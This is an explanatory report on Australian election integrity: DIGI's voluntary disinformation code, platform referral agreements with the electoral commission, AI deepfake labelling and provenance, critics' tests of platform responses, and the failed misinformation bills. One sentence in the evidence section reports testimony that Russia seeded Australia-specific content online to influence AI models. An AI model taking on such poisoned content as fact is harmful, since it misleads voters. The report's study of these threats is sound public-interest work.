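# The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) and election integrity in Australia: platform commitments, AI-generated political content and truth-in-advertising laws

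## What DIGI is and who polices election content in Australia

The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) is a non-profit industry association that represents large online platforms in Australia. It also administers the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation (the code), a set of voluntary commitments that it launched in February 2021 and revised in December 2022. Australia has held three national votes since the launch: the federal elections of May 2022 and May 2025, and the October 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. Over the same period, generative AI made it cheap to produce deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not. In its *Summary 4th report to government* (2026), the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, cited a survey in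 which 74% of Australian adults were concerned about misinformation, the highest rate in the world.

In June 2026, DIGI (2026) listed thirteen members in a submission on cultural policy: Apple, Discord, eBay, Google, HelloFresh, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest, Snap, Spotify, TikTok, Twitch and Yahoo. X, formerly Twitter, was not among them, although it was on the list that DIGI (2024) gave to a government review of online safety law two years earlier.

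DIGI describes two roles on its home page: advocacy, which includes proposing digital policy to government, and drafting and running industry codes. It therefore lobbies on how far the law should regulate platforms while also managing the disinformation code, the main substitute for such a law. That code has no legal backing, unlike the online safety codes DIGI helped write, which the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, has registered into law.

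### Who can act on false election content

The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), the independent body that runs federal elections and referendums, enforces two rules on election content under the Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918. The first, authorisation, requires electoral material to state who is responsible for it. The second, in section 329, makes it an offence to publish material during an election period that is likely to mislead a voter "in relation to the casting of a vote". In *Evans v Crichton-Browne* (1981), a case on an earlier version of the section, the High Court held that those words cover the act of recording a vote but not how a voter decides whom to support. The rule can therefore apply to a leaflet with wrong instructions for filling in a ballot paper, but not to one that misstates a rival's tax policy.

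The court's distinction roughly matches one made throughout the Australian debate, between electoral process misinformation and false claims about parties and policies. Electoral process misinformation means false claims about how, when or where to vote, or about how officials count the votes. The AEC has almost no power over false claims about parties and policies. No federal law prohibits a party from lying about its opponent in an advertisement. Consumer law prohibits misleading conduct in trade or commerce, which does not include campaigning. A candidate can sue for defamation, but a court is unlikely to decide the case before polling day. South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory have truth-in-political-advertising laws, which penalise electoral advertisements containing materially inaccurate and misleading statements of fact, but these apply only to their own elections.

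The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce (the Taskforce) advises the AEC on threats to a vote. According to the AEC's *Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce* (2025) page, it consists of federal agencies, some of which monitor foreign interference as part of their statutory work. Neither DIGI nor any platform is a member. The Taskforce provides information and advice. In May 2025, for example, after media reports alleged foreign interference in campaign activity linked to a community association, it announced that it had no information indicating such interference.

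ACMA monitors the code but cannot enforce it. It reports to the government on whether the code is adequate and presses companies to publish better data. In September 2024, InnovationAus' *Watchdog lashes platforms' 'patchy' misinformation data again* described the regulator as an overseer with few enforcement options. A bill then before Parliament would have let ACMA demand more information from companies and impose its own standard if the code kept falling short, backed by large civil penalties. The bill failed late that year, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noted that this left DIGI's code as the only instrument.

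Most decisions about individual posts therefore fall to the platforms, which may delete, label or demote even lawful content under their own terms of service. TikTok removed almost 21,000 videos in Australia during 2024 for breaching its harmful misinformation policies, according to The Nightly's *YouTube, Meta and TikTok reveal flood of fake content targeting Australians*. DIGI (2025) reported that YouTube had removed 5,169 videos uploaded from Australia in the same year, but that figure combines misinformation with spam and scams. Neither figure counts election content separately.

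Suppose a party pays for a properly authorised advertisement that falsely claims its opponent will cut the age pension. The AEC cannot act, because the advertisement names its source and the false claim is not about the process of casting a vote. The Taskforce has no foreign interference to assess, and ACMA has no power to order the advertisement's removal. The advertisement will run unless the platform blocks it under its own policies. Whether the code encourages platforms to have such policies depends on how DIGI drafted it.

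### How the code works

The code originated in the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's Digital Platforms Inquiry, which recommended a mandatory code on disinformation alone, enforced by a regulator (UTS, 2022). DIGI rejected the idea, warning that it would turn the media regulator, ACMA, into the "truth police", PYMNTS reported, citing *The Australian Financial Review*. In December 2019 the government instead asked the platforms to write a voluntary code, according to ACMA's report to government on the adequacy of digital platforms' disinformation measures. ACMA wanted the code to cover misinformation too, and DIGI included it. The code DIGI published on 22 February 2021 therefore covered more than the commission had proposed, but was much weaker in force.

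Under DIGI's *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2021), misinformation is digital content that meets three conditions. It is verifiably false, misleading or deceptive; users of a platform spread it; and its spread is reasonably likely to cause harm, whether or not anyone clearly intends that. Disinformation must also be false and likely to cause harm, but it spreads through "inauthentic behaviours", a term that takes in spam and other deceptive or bulk activity, often automated. In everyday usage the difference between the two words is the intent to deceive. The drafters chose conduct as the test, and a platform can observe conduct more easily than motive. Digital content includes material that AI has produced or altered, so deepfakes came within the code from the start. (Misinformation may yet drop out: UTS (2025) reported that DIGI's 2025 review of the code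 raises this as its primary question.)

In 2021 the code defined "harm" as an "imminent and serious threat" to democratic processes or to public goods such as health and safety. A false post about polling hours on the eve of an election would probably qualify. Years of claims that officials rig the count might not, because no single post poses an imminent threat. The UTS Centre for Media Transition's *Review of the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2022), a submission to DIGI, criticised the threshold for excluding slow damage to democratic debate. In December 2022 DIGI changed "serious and imminent" to "serious and credible", so the threat no longer has to be imminent. The same revision added commitments and reduced reporting duties for smaller platforms. DIGI's *Consultation opens on review of the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) describes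 the lighter reporting as a way to encourage smaller platforms to join.

The 2021 text required every company that adopted the code, called a signatory, to put in place safeguards against harm from disinformation and misinformation and to report on them each year. Most other commitments were optional, including those to cut off advertising money for disinformation, act against fake accounts, help users judge their sources, disclose who is behind political advertisements, and support research. A signatory was not bound by the commitments it left out, but it had to explain briefly why it left them out.

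Even the compulsory safeguards let companies choose their methods. The 2021 text offers thirteen examples, including human review, labels, lower ranking, account suspensions and payments to fact-checkers, but a company may use others. Signatories need not delete lawful content solely because it is false, or mark whether their users' posts are true. The code does not cover private messaging or email. DIGI justified this flexibility by pointing to the differences between services, since a search engine and a video platform cannot use the same tools. As a result, two companies can both comply while doing very different amounts.

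The yearly transparency reports are the main check on what signatories do. The companies write them, an independent reviewer appointed by DIGI reviews them, and DIGI publishes them. Hal Crawford was the first reviewer and wrote best-practice guidelines for the companies; Shaun Davies reviewed the reports published in May 2025, according to DIGI's *Transparency reporting* page. The first set came out three months after the launch, and each later set covers the previous calendar year. The reports covering the May 2022 election appeared in May 2023, and those covering the May 2025 election appeared in June 2026, too late to correct a platform's conduct during the campaign.

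The code also promised a complaints facility within six months of its launch. DIGI announced one in October 2021, a few weeks late, with a public portal and a three-person independent panel (BusinessLIVE, *Big Tech-backed group launches misinformation adjudication panel in Australia*, 2021). ACMA (2021) welcomed it and called a responsive complaints system with robust governance a critical part of effective self-regulation. Members of the public may complain that a signatory has materially breached its commitments, but DIGI refers complaints about individual items of content to the platform, so the panel offers no remedy to a voter who sees a false advertisement two days before polling day. DIGI keeps some distance from the panel's decisions. When the panel heard a complaint against X, DIGI attended as observer and secretary, according to an account that the blog North Coast Voices reposted.

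The heaviest sanction in the 2021 text is removal from the code. There are no fines, and a signatory may leave by notifying DIGI. Removal can embarrass a company that values its standing with government and advertisers, but for other companies it mainly ends the duty to report.

### Political content under the code

The code's definition of harm includes voter fraud, voter interference and voting misinformation as examples. All three concern the voting process, which section 329 also covers in part. The 2021 text treated claims about parties and policies differently. It excluded political advertising and any content that a registered political party had authorised, which would include an unpaid video on a party's own page. It also excluded satire, government-authorised content and news covered by a published editorial code.

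DIGI defined political advertising broadly. The term covered paid advertisements by or for a party, advertisements that advocate an outcome in an election or referendum, advertisements in campaigns on social issues of public concern, and anything that Australian law regulates as political advertising. This breadth enlarged the exemption for political advertising, since even an advertisement from a referendum campaign group with no ties to any party qualified.

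The exemption was not quite complete, because a signatory could still treat excluded content as disinformation if it decided that a specific instance clearly met the definition, as it might if a network of fake accounts promoted a party's video. Under another clause, however, political advertising "is not Misinformation or Disinformation for the purposes of the Code", which is hard to reconcile with that power in the case of paid advertisements. On either reading, the choice was the company's, and companies could still write stricter rules of their own.

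Under the code, signatories that opted in to the commitment on political advertising would adopt policies giving users "greater transparency about the source of Political Advertising". DIGI's suggested measures included verifying advertisers, banning advertisements that conceal who placed them, and showing users whether an advertisement had targeted them. Signatories could also choose not to target people by their inferred political affiliation. The commitment is similar to the existing legal requirement for authorisation. Both help voters see who is behind an advertisement, but neither requires its claims to be true, so the false pension advertisement could satisfy both.

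There is a principled case for stopping there. The preamble warns that words like "misinformation" become politically charged when people use them against opponents on questions where reasonable people disagree, and the guiding principles oppose forcing platforms to remove otherwise lawful content only because someone alleges it is false. A platform that ruled on party claims during a campaign would be doing a job that Parliament has not given even to the AEC. Because of this restraint, the 2021 version of the code did nothing to fill the largest gap in federal election law.

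### The companies that have signed

The seven signatories are Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, the online marketplace Redbubble, TikTok and the livestreaming service Twitch. MLex's *Big Tech platforms block 'millions of fake accounts' in Australia* (2026) listed the same seven in June but described them as DIGI members. Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*, which covered ACMA's fifth annual report to government, also gave the total as seven. Older lists with eight names include Adobe.

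Signing the code is separate from belonging to DIGI. Redbubble has signed but does not appear on DIGI's member list, and seven members, including Snap, Discord and Pinterest, have not signed. X, which was among the early adopters of the code as Twitter, is now neither a member nor a signatory. The complaints panel removed it as a signatory in November 2023. The AEC's rules on authorisation and on casting a vote still apply to what people publish on X, but the company does not have to give DIGI a transparency report, and the panel cannot hold it to the code's commitments.

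## The case for voluntary cooperation: agreements with the electoral commission and promises on AI content

Supporters of voluntary cooperation point out that a platform can often do more than the law requires, and act sooner. It can remove a lawful post that breaks the platform's rules without waiting for a court. TikTok (2023) told the AEC that it aims to review reported content within 24 hours, and that during the 2022 election it had sometimes done so within a few hours.

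In 2024 DIGI told a Senate committee that rules for AI need to be flexible, and that voluntary frameworks would allow "a rapid and internationally coordinated approach to AI governance". According to the committee's report, *Impacts of AI on democracy*, DIGI also wanted Australia to avoid diverging from its major trade partners. Lucinda Longcroft, Google's director of government affairs in Australia, told the committee that a law against election deepfakes should not be open to partisan use. Referrals from the AEC carry less of that risk, because the AEC does not judge claims about parties and policies.

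The AEC has its own reasons to cooperate. Tom Rogers, then Electoral Commissioner, told the committee that the AEC lacked both the legislative tools and the technical capability to deal with false AI-generated content about the election process. No law requires anyone to label such content, so the AEC said its ability to identify it "will depend on the support of others". This is a good reason to work with the companies that make and host the content, but also a reason to change the law. Rogers mentioned both possibilities. The overseas measures he listed included mandatory codes for technology companies and mandatory watermarking of AI-generated electoral content.

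### The 2022 Statement of Intent

Before the May 2022 election, the AEC put in writing its arrangements with Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, all signatories to the code at the time. Under the *Election Working Arrangements between the Australian Electoral Commission and Online Platforms*, the AEC could refer content that appeared to break Commonwealth electoral law or a platform's own terms of service on the integrity of electoral processes, including any terms that put the platform's code commitments into effect.

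The AEC sent each referral through the channel the company had chosen, such as an online portal or a dedicated email address. The company could ask for the post's exact web address and the law the AEC believed the post had broken. It then reviewed the post and told the AEC its decision. In urgent cases, companies were not meant to refuse or delay help merely because a referral was in the wrong form.

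Each company settled the details with the AEC separately. These could include response times for critical and non-critical cases, and "trusted flagger" status, which identifies reports as coming from a recognised body. The published document set no deadline in hours and committed companies only to respond "expeditiously and diligently" to reasonable requests.

The AEC kept its legal powers, including the power to seek an injunction against unlawful material, but the company alone decided whether a lawful post had broken its platform's terms. The statement was not legally binding, and a company could leave on ten business days' notice.

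The AEC and the companies intended the statement to complement the code, which offers no quick remedy for an individual post. The statement gave the AEC a way to raise individual posts with the companies during the campaign.

A cartoon video by Pauline Hanson's One Nation, a minor party, shows how AEC referrals could work. It depicts the Labor senator Penny Wong handing over postal votes in the names of dead people. Facebook and TikTok removed it after the AEC reported it, according to SBS's *Facebook, TikTok pull satirical One Nation video alleging voter fraud*. One Nation had authorised the video, so it fell under the code's exemption for party content, and neither company had a clear duty to act. The removals are good evidence that AEC referrals and the companies' own policies can work, but weak evidence for the code.

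The AEC also asked platforms to remove posts that cast doubt on the security of postal voting. Crikey reported that some of these posts repeated conspiracy theories from supporters of Donald Trump in the United States.

Rogers signed the statement on 6 May, and the companies signed between 12 May and 20 May, the day before the election. It expired on 30 June. Referrals did not depend on the signatures, because the AEC already had working arrangements with each company. The statement mainly made this existing practice public and gave it a common form. For example, the AEC's list of its correspondence includes an email exchange with TikTok about electoral misinformation on 29 March, a meeting on 5 April and a content referral on 29 April.

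DIGI appears in the statement only as the administrator of the code. It did not sign the statement, took on no duties under it and had no part in handling referrals. There is no public account of whether it helped to negotiate or draft the text. Its clearest role was in complaints about the code. The AEC's *Making a complaint about online misinformation or disinformation*, a Taskforce fact sheet, advised people to report a false post to the platform, and to contact DIGI if they believed a signatory was not complying with the code.

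### The Electoral Council statement

The next agreement was the *Statement of Intent* of the Electoral Council of Australia and New Zealand (ECANZ), which brings together the bodies that run elections in the two countries. ECANZ's Australian members adopted the statement, which follows the 2022 text closely but applies more broadly, to federal, state and territory elections, by-elections and referendums. It can also guide arrangements for large local government elections. Like the earlier statement, it is not legally binding, and a platform can withdraw on ten business days' notice.

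Microsoft and TikTok were the first to endorse the Australian Statement of Intent with Online Platforms. Google and Meta followed in early 2023, according to ECANZ's *Publication of Australian Statement of Intent with Online Platforms*. ECANZ does not list Twitter, which had signed the 2022 statement, as an endorser.

This time DIGI had a documented role, as ECANZ thanked it for having "supported the development of the Statement". ECANZ did not say whether DIGI had helped to write the text, brought the companies together or persuaded them to endorse it. The statement gave DIGI no continuing function, and each platform was to agree the practical details directly with the relevant electoral commission.

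The statement applied during the 2023 referendum and the 2025 election. It was due to expire on 31 December 2025 unless ECANZ and the platforms renewed it, and there is no public sign that they did. Referrals could continue even if the statement has expired. The Victorian Electoral Commission's *Connect with us on social media* page describes separate escalation arrangements that also include Reddit, Snap, X and Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat.

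### Referrals in 2023 and 2025

Parliament changed the referendum rules in early 2023, and the AEC wrote to platforms to explain when it might contact them about referendum content. It emailed the letter to TikTok on 9 May. In that email, *Proposed Referendum Update* (2023), the AEC said that its public register of disinformation would cover only the referendum process and that it would not check claims made by the Yes and No campaigns. It sent Twitter the same update.

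In its reply of 17 May, *Proposed Referendum Update* (2023), Google told the AEC that it had extended its political advertising policy, previously limited to federal elections, to referendums and to state and territory elections. It was also encouraging advertisers to verify their identity early. The extension is the sort of change that supporters of voluntary cooperation have in mind, since Google made it within weeks of the new law and before Parliament had approved the referendum.

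Twitter had not endorsed the ECANZ statement, but the AEC continued to send it removal requests. The AEC's *FOI Request LEX4335, Schedule of Released Documents*, an index of files released under freedom of information law, lists more than thirty receipts from Twitter for such requests between 27 April and 5 July 2023. The receipts show that the channel stayed open, but the index does not describe the posts or record how many Twitter removed, so it cannot show how well the channel worked.

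By 2025 the AEC was dealing with a wider group of companies. In a fact sheet for that year's election, the AEC (2025) named Meta, Google, YouTube, Snap, Tencent, TikTok, X, Microsoft, OpenAI, Reddit and Bluesky. The fact sheet did not mention DIGI. Of these companies, only Meta, Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok and Microsoft were signatories to the code at the time, so much of this cooperation took place outside the code.

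According to the fact sheet, when someone posted wrong information about enrolling or voting, or published electoral material without proper authorisation, the AEC preferred to contact that person first and explain the problem. It went to the platform when this was impossible or ineffective. It also alerted platforms when people posted harassment or threats against its staff.

Little information is available about the number of referrals in 2025. The AEC's *Disinformation register* contains nine entries for the election, and only one records a referral to a platform. That entry concerns a TikTok post suggesting that people could force a new election by writing certain words on their ballot papers. Such votes are informal, so officials do not count them. The register lists prominent falsehoods rather than all referrals, so the true number was probably higher.

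The AEC publishes much better figures on its legal duties than on its referrals to platforms. Its *2025 federal election report* (2025) records 7,418 electoral communications reviewed for authorisation and 1,677 breaches between 2 February and polling day. Comparable figures for referrals would include how many posts the AEC reported, how many each company removed and how long it took. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how well companies kept their side of the arrangement.

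### Promises on AI-generated content

DIGI's members have made most of their AI commitments through product policies that apply worldwide. DIGI's *Tech companies release latest data on misinformation fight under Australian code* (2025) summarised these when the signatories published their transparency reports that June. The reports covered 2024, so they describe preparations for the May 2025 election but not the campaign itself.

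Some measures are visible to users. Meta introduced new ways to identify and label AI-generated content, and TikTok improved its labels. Google requires advertisers to disclose prominently when election advertisements contain AI-generated or digitally altered material, while Meta told the Senate committee that it required disclosure in some advertisements about elections, politics or social issues. Meta also said it might add a more visible label to content that carried a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.

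AI tools that watermark their output usually embed a signal that people cannot see but detection software can read. Google extended its watermark, SynthID, to text and video in 2024. A watermark helps a platform recognise the output of a cooperating company's tool, but it helps a person scrolling past a video only if the platform also displays a label. Platforms cannot use watermarks to detect content from tools that do not add them.

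Another approach is to attach provenance data, which records where a file came from. Adobe, then a signatory to the code, helped create an open standard called Content Credentials, which attaches details such as the creator's name, the date and the editing tools used. Google joined C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, and TikTok became the first video platform to use Content Credentials. The credentials can help a campaign show that a video is genuine, but missing credentials are little evidence that a file is fake, because many genuine files have none.

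YouTube also lets people ask it to remove AI-generated or altered content that looks or sounds like them. A candidate could use this process against a deepfake even if the video broke no electoral law. But the candidate would have to find the video first, and YouTube would decide whether to remove it.

Google told the committee that its Gemini chatbot would not answer certain election questions and would direct users to Google Search. In 2024 the AEC ran its own checks on whether tools such as Meta AI gave false information about Australian elections, according to iTnews' *AEC checks Meta AI's handling of election questions*, and met Meta to discuss safeguards.

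Fewer measures were specific to Australia. DIGI reported that Microsoft had set up a dedicated escalation point in Australia and trained more than 150 people to combat misinformation. It also listed the Microsoft-2024 Elections site, where people could report deceptive AI election content, as an Australian initiative. DIGI did not report how many Australians used the site or whether it stayed open for the 2025 vote. Meta and the fact-checking service AAP FactCheck ran a media literacy campaign that reached 2.5 million Australians.

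Companies also enforced their advertising rules in Australia. During 2024, Google rejected more than 42,000 political advertisements from unverified advertisers, and Meta removed more than 95,000 for breaking its policies on social issues, elections and politics, according to AAP's *YouTube, Meta, TikTok reveal misinformation tidal wave*. These figures do not show how many of the advertisements contained AI-generated material or false claims.

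The promise most directly connected to elections was also global. In February 2024, technology companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, undertaking to deploy technology against AI content meant to deceive voters. There were 25 signatories by the Senate committee's count. DIGI cited the accord to the committee as an example of what voluntary commitments could achieve. The accord focused on elections in 2024, but Australia's next federal election was not until 2025.

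The AEC therefore wrote to X, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Adobe in late 2024 to ask whether their commitments would extend to Australia. Seven of the eight replied that they remained committed and described how their work would apply to the 2025 election. The AEC did not name the eighth. Informal cooperation achieved something real in getting seven large companies to restate a lapsing promise for a medium-sized country, but the AEC had no way to compel the other company to reply.

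ACMA (2025) independently confirmed that companies had adopted some of these measures. It found that signatories were continuing to update their AI policies and were incorporating industry-wide standards on labelling and provenance. The effect of these measures is harder to establish than their adoption, because a researcher would need to know what share of deceptive AI content carried labels and whether voters who saw a label were less likely to believe the content.

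### Evidence that cooperation worked

The strongest claim of success concerns the 2022 election. That August, the AEC (2022) said it had seen "much lower levels of electoral mis and disinformation" than in elections in other like-minded democracies. Rogers said the AEC's relationships with platforms had "made a big difference".

DIGI's managing director, Sunita Bose, said in 2023 that the code had "positively contributed" to the AEC's finding through signatories' work on electoral integrity. Information Age (2023) attributed the result partly to "binding transparency requirements", although the code is voluntary.

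The AEC's comparison deserves some weight because its staff watched for false claims throughout the campaign and were in contact with electoral bodies overseas. But the announcement contained no figures, named no comparison countries and did not explain how the AEC had measured misinformation. The AEC was also assessing its own work, and Rogers called it a great result for the agency's Reputation Management Strategy.

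Even if the comparison is right, it does not isolate the effect of the code. In its announcement, the AEC credited its own strategy, the Taskforce, the platforms' administrators and Australians' intolerance of such content, and did not mention DIGI or the code. Regardless of the code, Australia also has compulsory voting and counts paper ballots by hand in front of party scrutineers, which may make false claims about turnout or voting machines less persuasive than elsewhere.

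A better test would compare the same kind of false claim on signatory and non-signatory platforms during one election, or on the same platforms before and after 2021. The transparency reports do not include either comparison. Information Age reported that, of the misinformation videos TikTok removed, the share taken down before anyone viewed them rose from 37.6% in the first quarter of 2022 to 69.8% in the fourth. TikTok clearly got faster, but because the figure covers only videos it found and removed, we cannot tell from it how much misinformation remained or whether TikTok improved because of the code.

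The Taskforce's findings for 2022 and 2025 are also narrower than they may appear. According to the AEC's *Taskforce advice provides assurance on 2022 federal election* (2022), the agencies identified no foreign or other interference that had compromised the delivery of the election and would undermine public confidence in the results. The Taskforce's board gave the same assurance about 2025, which the acting commissioner, Jeff Pope, welcomed in the AEC's *Taskforce provides assurance on the 2025 federal election* (2025). The board used the same wording in the Taskforce's *EIAT Board advice to the Electoral Commissioner on the 2026 Farrer by-election* (2026).

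This standard wording sets a high threshold, so an attempt at interference that had little effect would not contradict it. For example, Devon Whittle of the advocacy group Global Shield Australia told a parliamentary inquiry that Russia had seeded the internet with Australia-specific content to influence AI models, apparently without a direct effect on the country, according to AAP's *Poisoned chatbots, foreign actors could taint election*. The finding also does not measure how much misinformation voters saw. The Wire's *Misinformation was rife during 2025 elections* reported research in which nearly 60% of adults said they had encountered misinformation before the 2025 vote. The underlying study, *Unpacking election misinformation*, used a survey and interviews, so it recorded what people believed to be false rather than a verified count. Both findings can be correct, since voters can see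 a lot of misinformation in an election that officials run without serious interference.

The Taskforce concluded that the use of AI did not interfere with the delivery of the 2025 election and was unlikely to have affected Australians' trust in the results. The AEC had seen campaigns use generative AI for political messaging and advertising. Neither the AEC nor the Taskforce was responsible for deciding whether any of that material misled people about a candidate or a policy.

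## The case that voluntary commitments are not enough: the Voice referendum, X and the review of the code

Before the October 2023 referendum, Rogers said that online electoral misinformation had reached the highest level the AEC had recorded. The AEC had reported in 2022 that levels were much lower than in comparable democracies, which is consistent with a record by Australia's own standards. The record does not prove that the code failed, since a divisive referendum might attract more false claims whatever the platforms did. But the referendum was the first national vote since DIGI had strengthened the code in December 2022, and critics treated it as a test.

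A Senate committee heard many of their criticisms before the vote. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Challenges in the online referendum debate*, the university fact-checking unit RMIT FactLab said there was no evidence that the code had significantly slowed the spread of misinformation. The Australia Institute, a think tank, said the signatories had failed to take meaningful action. Reset.Tech Australia, a research and policy group that argues for stricter regulation of platforms, said that letting the industry write the rules had produced weak protections and that companies could choose whether to accept them.

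The committee also heard that a voluntary system depends on each company's internal priorities, which can change quickly. The example given was the decline of Twitter's trust and safety team, the staff responsible for preventing harm on the platform. Alice Dawkins, Reset.Tech Australia's executive director, said most of the safety features on Twitter and Facebook had resulted from outside pressure. Rita Jabri Markwell of the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network said some companies wanted regulation because it would place the same demands on competitors that were doing nothing.

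DIGI can answer that the code has improved in response to criticism. In 2021, ACMA complained that a company could comply without acting on falsehoods that gradually erode trust in public institutions, and DIGI lowered the threshold for harm the following year. Meta also told the committee that Australian users had to click past a warning to see a post its fact-checkers had rated false, and that it kept political advertisements in a public library for seven years. The committee could not establish how reliably companies applied such policies to false claims about voting.

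### Reset.Tech's test of user reports

For *How do platforms respond to user-reports of electoral process misinformation?* (2023), Reset.Tech Australia's researchers collected 99 posts by searching the platforms and looking through accounts they already knew. Most claimed that Australian elections were rigged, that ballots were stolen or that the referendum was illegal. Australian fact-checkers had already rejected these claims. The researchers left out posts about whether officials would count ticks and crosses on referendum ballot papers, which was a separate dispute at the time.

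The researchers first watched the posts for a week without reporting them, to see what the platforms would do unprompted. They then reported every post through the tools available to ordinary users and watched for another two weeks.

| Platform | Posts | Removed or labelled in the week before reporting | Removed or labelled in the two weeks after reporting | Response the researchers expected under the platform's rules |
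|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25 | 1 (4%) | 8 (32%) | Removal |
| Facebook | 24 | 1 (4%) | 0 | Reduced visibility |
| X | 50 | 0 | 0 | Label or removal |

These are best-case figures for the platforms. The researchers could not tell whether TikTok had removed a missing video or its creator had deleted it, and other users may have reported some posts earlier. The posts that disappeared also looked much like those that stayed up, so the researchers doubted that the platforms were applying their rules systematically.

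The Facebook result is the hardest to interpret. Facebook's policy for this kind of claim was to show it to fewer people, which outsiders cannot observe directly. The three Facebook videos in the sample gained 2,425 views in the week before reporting and about 960 a week afterwards. Facebook may have demoted them, or views may have fallen as the videos aged. The sample was also so small that, even if the researchers had picked the posts at random, a result of zero out of 24 would be consistent with Facebook acting on as many as one report in eight.

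X's result is clearer, although its policy said only that it "may" label or remove such posts. Reset.Tech Australia treated this as a promise to do one or the other. X took no visible action on 50 reports, so even if it broke no promise, it made very little use of its policy.

Reset.Tech Australia stressed that the posts kept gaining views after it reported them, but the gains were small. The TikTok videos had 246,123 views between them and added only 825 over the three weeks. Most people who saw them had done so before the test began, so even a prompt response to the reports would have prevented little exposure. A platform would have to catch such posts soon after publication to reduce exposure substantially.

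The group had an interest in the outcome because a poor result for the platforms helped its argument against letting companies write codes for a regulator to enforce. The government's draft misinformation bill took that approach, and the group timed the study for the consultation on the bill. It published its counts, so readers can check the arithmetic, but they have to trust the researchers' choice of posts. The group also acknowledged that the sample was small and said it had no ties to either referendum campaign.

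The results do not show that any company broke the code. As Reset.Tech Australia acknowledged, the code requires signatories to publish policies and provide a reporting tool, but does not oblige them to remove or demote false claims about voting. A defender of the code could reasonably argue that the study tested the companies against a standard they never accepted. Reset.Tech Australia saw the lack of an obligation to act as the problem, because a reporting tool is of little use to voters if the company can ignore the reports.

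### The complaint against X

In September 2023, weeks before the referendum, X removed the option to report a post as misleading about politics, though users could still report posts for other reasons, such as hate speech. Reset.Tech Australia found that X had kept the option in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act imposes binding duties on large platforms.

Reset.Tech Australia complained to DIGI, and this time it could point to a specific commitment. The code requires each signatory to give users accessible tools for reporting content that violates its policies. X still had a policy against false information about elections, but Australians no longer had a dedicated way to report violations of it.

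The complaint went to the code's independent complaints committee. On 27 November 2023 the committee found that X had committed a serious breach by closing the reporting channel, and it withdrew X's signatory status. DIGI announced the decision and said that X had neither cooperated nor done anything to remedy the breach.

DIGI can fairly cite the case as evidence that the complaints system is independent. The committee ruled against X, one of the code's best-known signatories, on a complaint from one of the code's most persistent critics. The ruling came about two months after X made the change, which is faster than most litigation.

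The decision, however, came six weeks after the referendum, too late to help voters. The committee could not order X to restore the reporting option, and removing X from the code mainly freed it from its duty to report. X had already shown, by declining to cooperate, that it cared little about the embarrassment, so the penalty had less force against X than it would have had against other signatories, even though X most needed one.

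The case also shows how narrow the enforceable part of the code is. X breached its commitments by removing the reporting tool. When Reset.Tech Australia ran its test, X still had the tool but took no visible action on any of the 50 reports. The code gave the group no clear ground to complain about that inaction alone.

### ACMA's findings on the companies' data

Reset.Tech Australia had to rely on a small sample because only the platforms hold the complete records. The code responds to this problem with transparency reports, which ACMA reviews for the government. ACMA called for a clear measurement framework as early as 2021. In its third report, ACMA (2024) noted that it had raised concerns about the companies' reporting in earlier reviews. InnovationAus used the word "patchy" to sum up how the regulator saw the data that year.

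ACMA was somewhat more positive in its fourth report, published in September 2025, finding that most signatories had made modest improvements. But Brookes reported in *Big tech's platform fact checking 'stalling' in Australia* that the regulator was concerned about fact-checking, and that some companies had stopped giving details of their fact-checking work in Australia. Facebook and Instagram showed fact-checkers' warning labels on about 3 million fewer items in Australia in 2024 than in 2023, counting reshares.

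That fall is hard to interpret. Fact-checkers may have reviewed fewer posts, users may have shared fewer false ones, or a few popular falsehoods may have inflated the earlier total. Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States cannot explain the fall, because Meta did not announce that decision until January 2025. The announcement still worried the Australian government. Fortune (2025) reported that the treasurer said disinformation and misinformation had become a growing part of social media and pointed to public funding for the ABC and the newswire AAP as sources of reliable information.

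By 2026 most of the seven signatories were supplying a substantial proportion of data specific to Australia, according to Telecompaper's summary of ACMA's fifth report. ACMA still found gaps in standard metrics and in how far readers could compare companies' figures. For example, if one company counts the videos it removes and another counts every reshare of a labelled post, the larger number doesn't show which company did more.

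DIGI views the reports more favourably. According to DIGI, when the signatories published their 2024 data, Bose said the reports showed "just how seriously platforms are taking their responsibilities", and that companies were investing heavily in election integrity and AI labels. The reports support her claim that companies are active, but they do not show how much misinformation the companies missed, which ACMA and outside researchers would need to know to judge whether the activity works.

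DIGI has also asked whether a common set of metrics is achievable. This is harder because signatories' services differ, but that is a weaker excuse for companies whose services are similar. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram could each report how many Australian videos users flagged as electoral misinformation, how many the platform removed and how long removal took.

### The abandoned misinformation bills

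The government tried to give ACMA the power to demand such figures. It announced plans for new legislation in January 2023 and released a draft bill for consultation that year. Under the system described in the Parliament of Australia chapter, ACMA could first require companies to keep records and hand over information, including data on how well their measures worked. It could then register an industry code, which would make the code enforceable. If industry efforts still proved insufficient, ACMA could impose its own standard.

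These powers would have addressed both weaknesses the referendum exposed. ACMA could have asked X how many reports of electoral misinformation it had received and what it had done about them. Losing its status as a signatory to a voluntary code would not have freed X from a mandatory standard. The proposal dealt with companies' systems, and ACMA would not have ruled on individual posts.

DIGI's position had changed since 2019, when it warned against making the regulator the "truth police". ACMA recommended reserve powers for itself in its June 2021 report to the government, and DIGI supported the idea in principle after the government released the report in March 2022. The model suited DIGI better than the mandatory code that the competition regulator had first proposed, because the industry would still write the first set of rules. Reset.Tech Australia opposed it for the same reason. It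 argued that extra powers for ACMA would achieve little if the code itself did not work.

The government introduced a revised bill in 2024, with fines of up to 5% of a company's yearly turnover. Critics feared that companies would remove lawful opinions to avoid such large fines, and that a government agency would influence what counted as false. Elon Musk, the owner of X, compared the government to "fascists". In November 2024 the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, abandoned the bill. She said there was "no pathway to legislate this proposal through the senate", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Australia Ditches Plans to Fine Tech Giants for Misinformation*.

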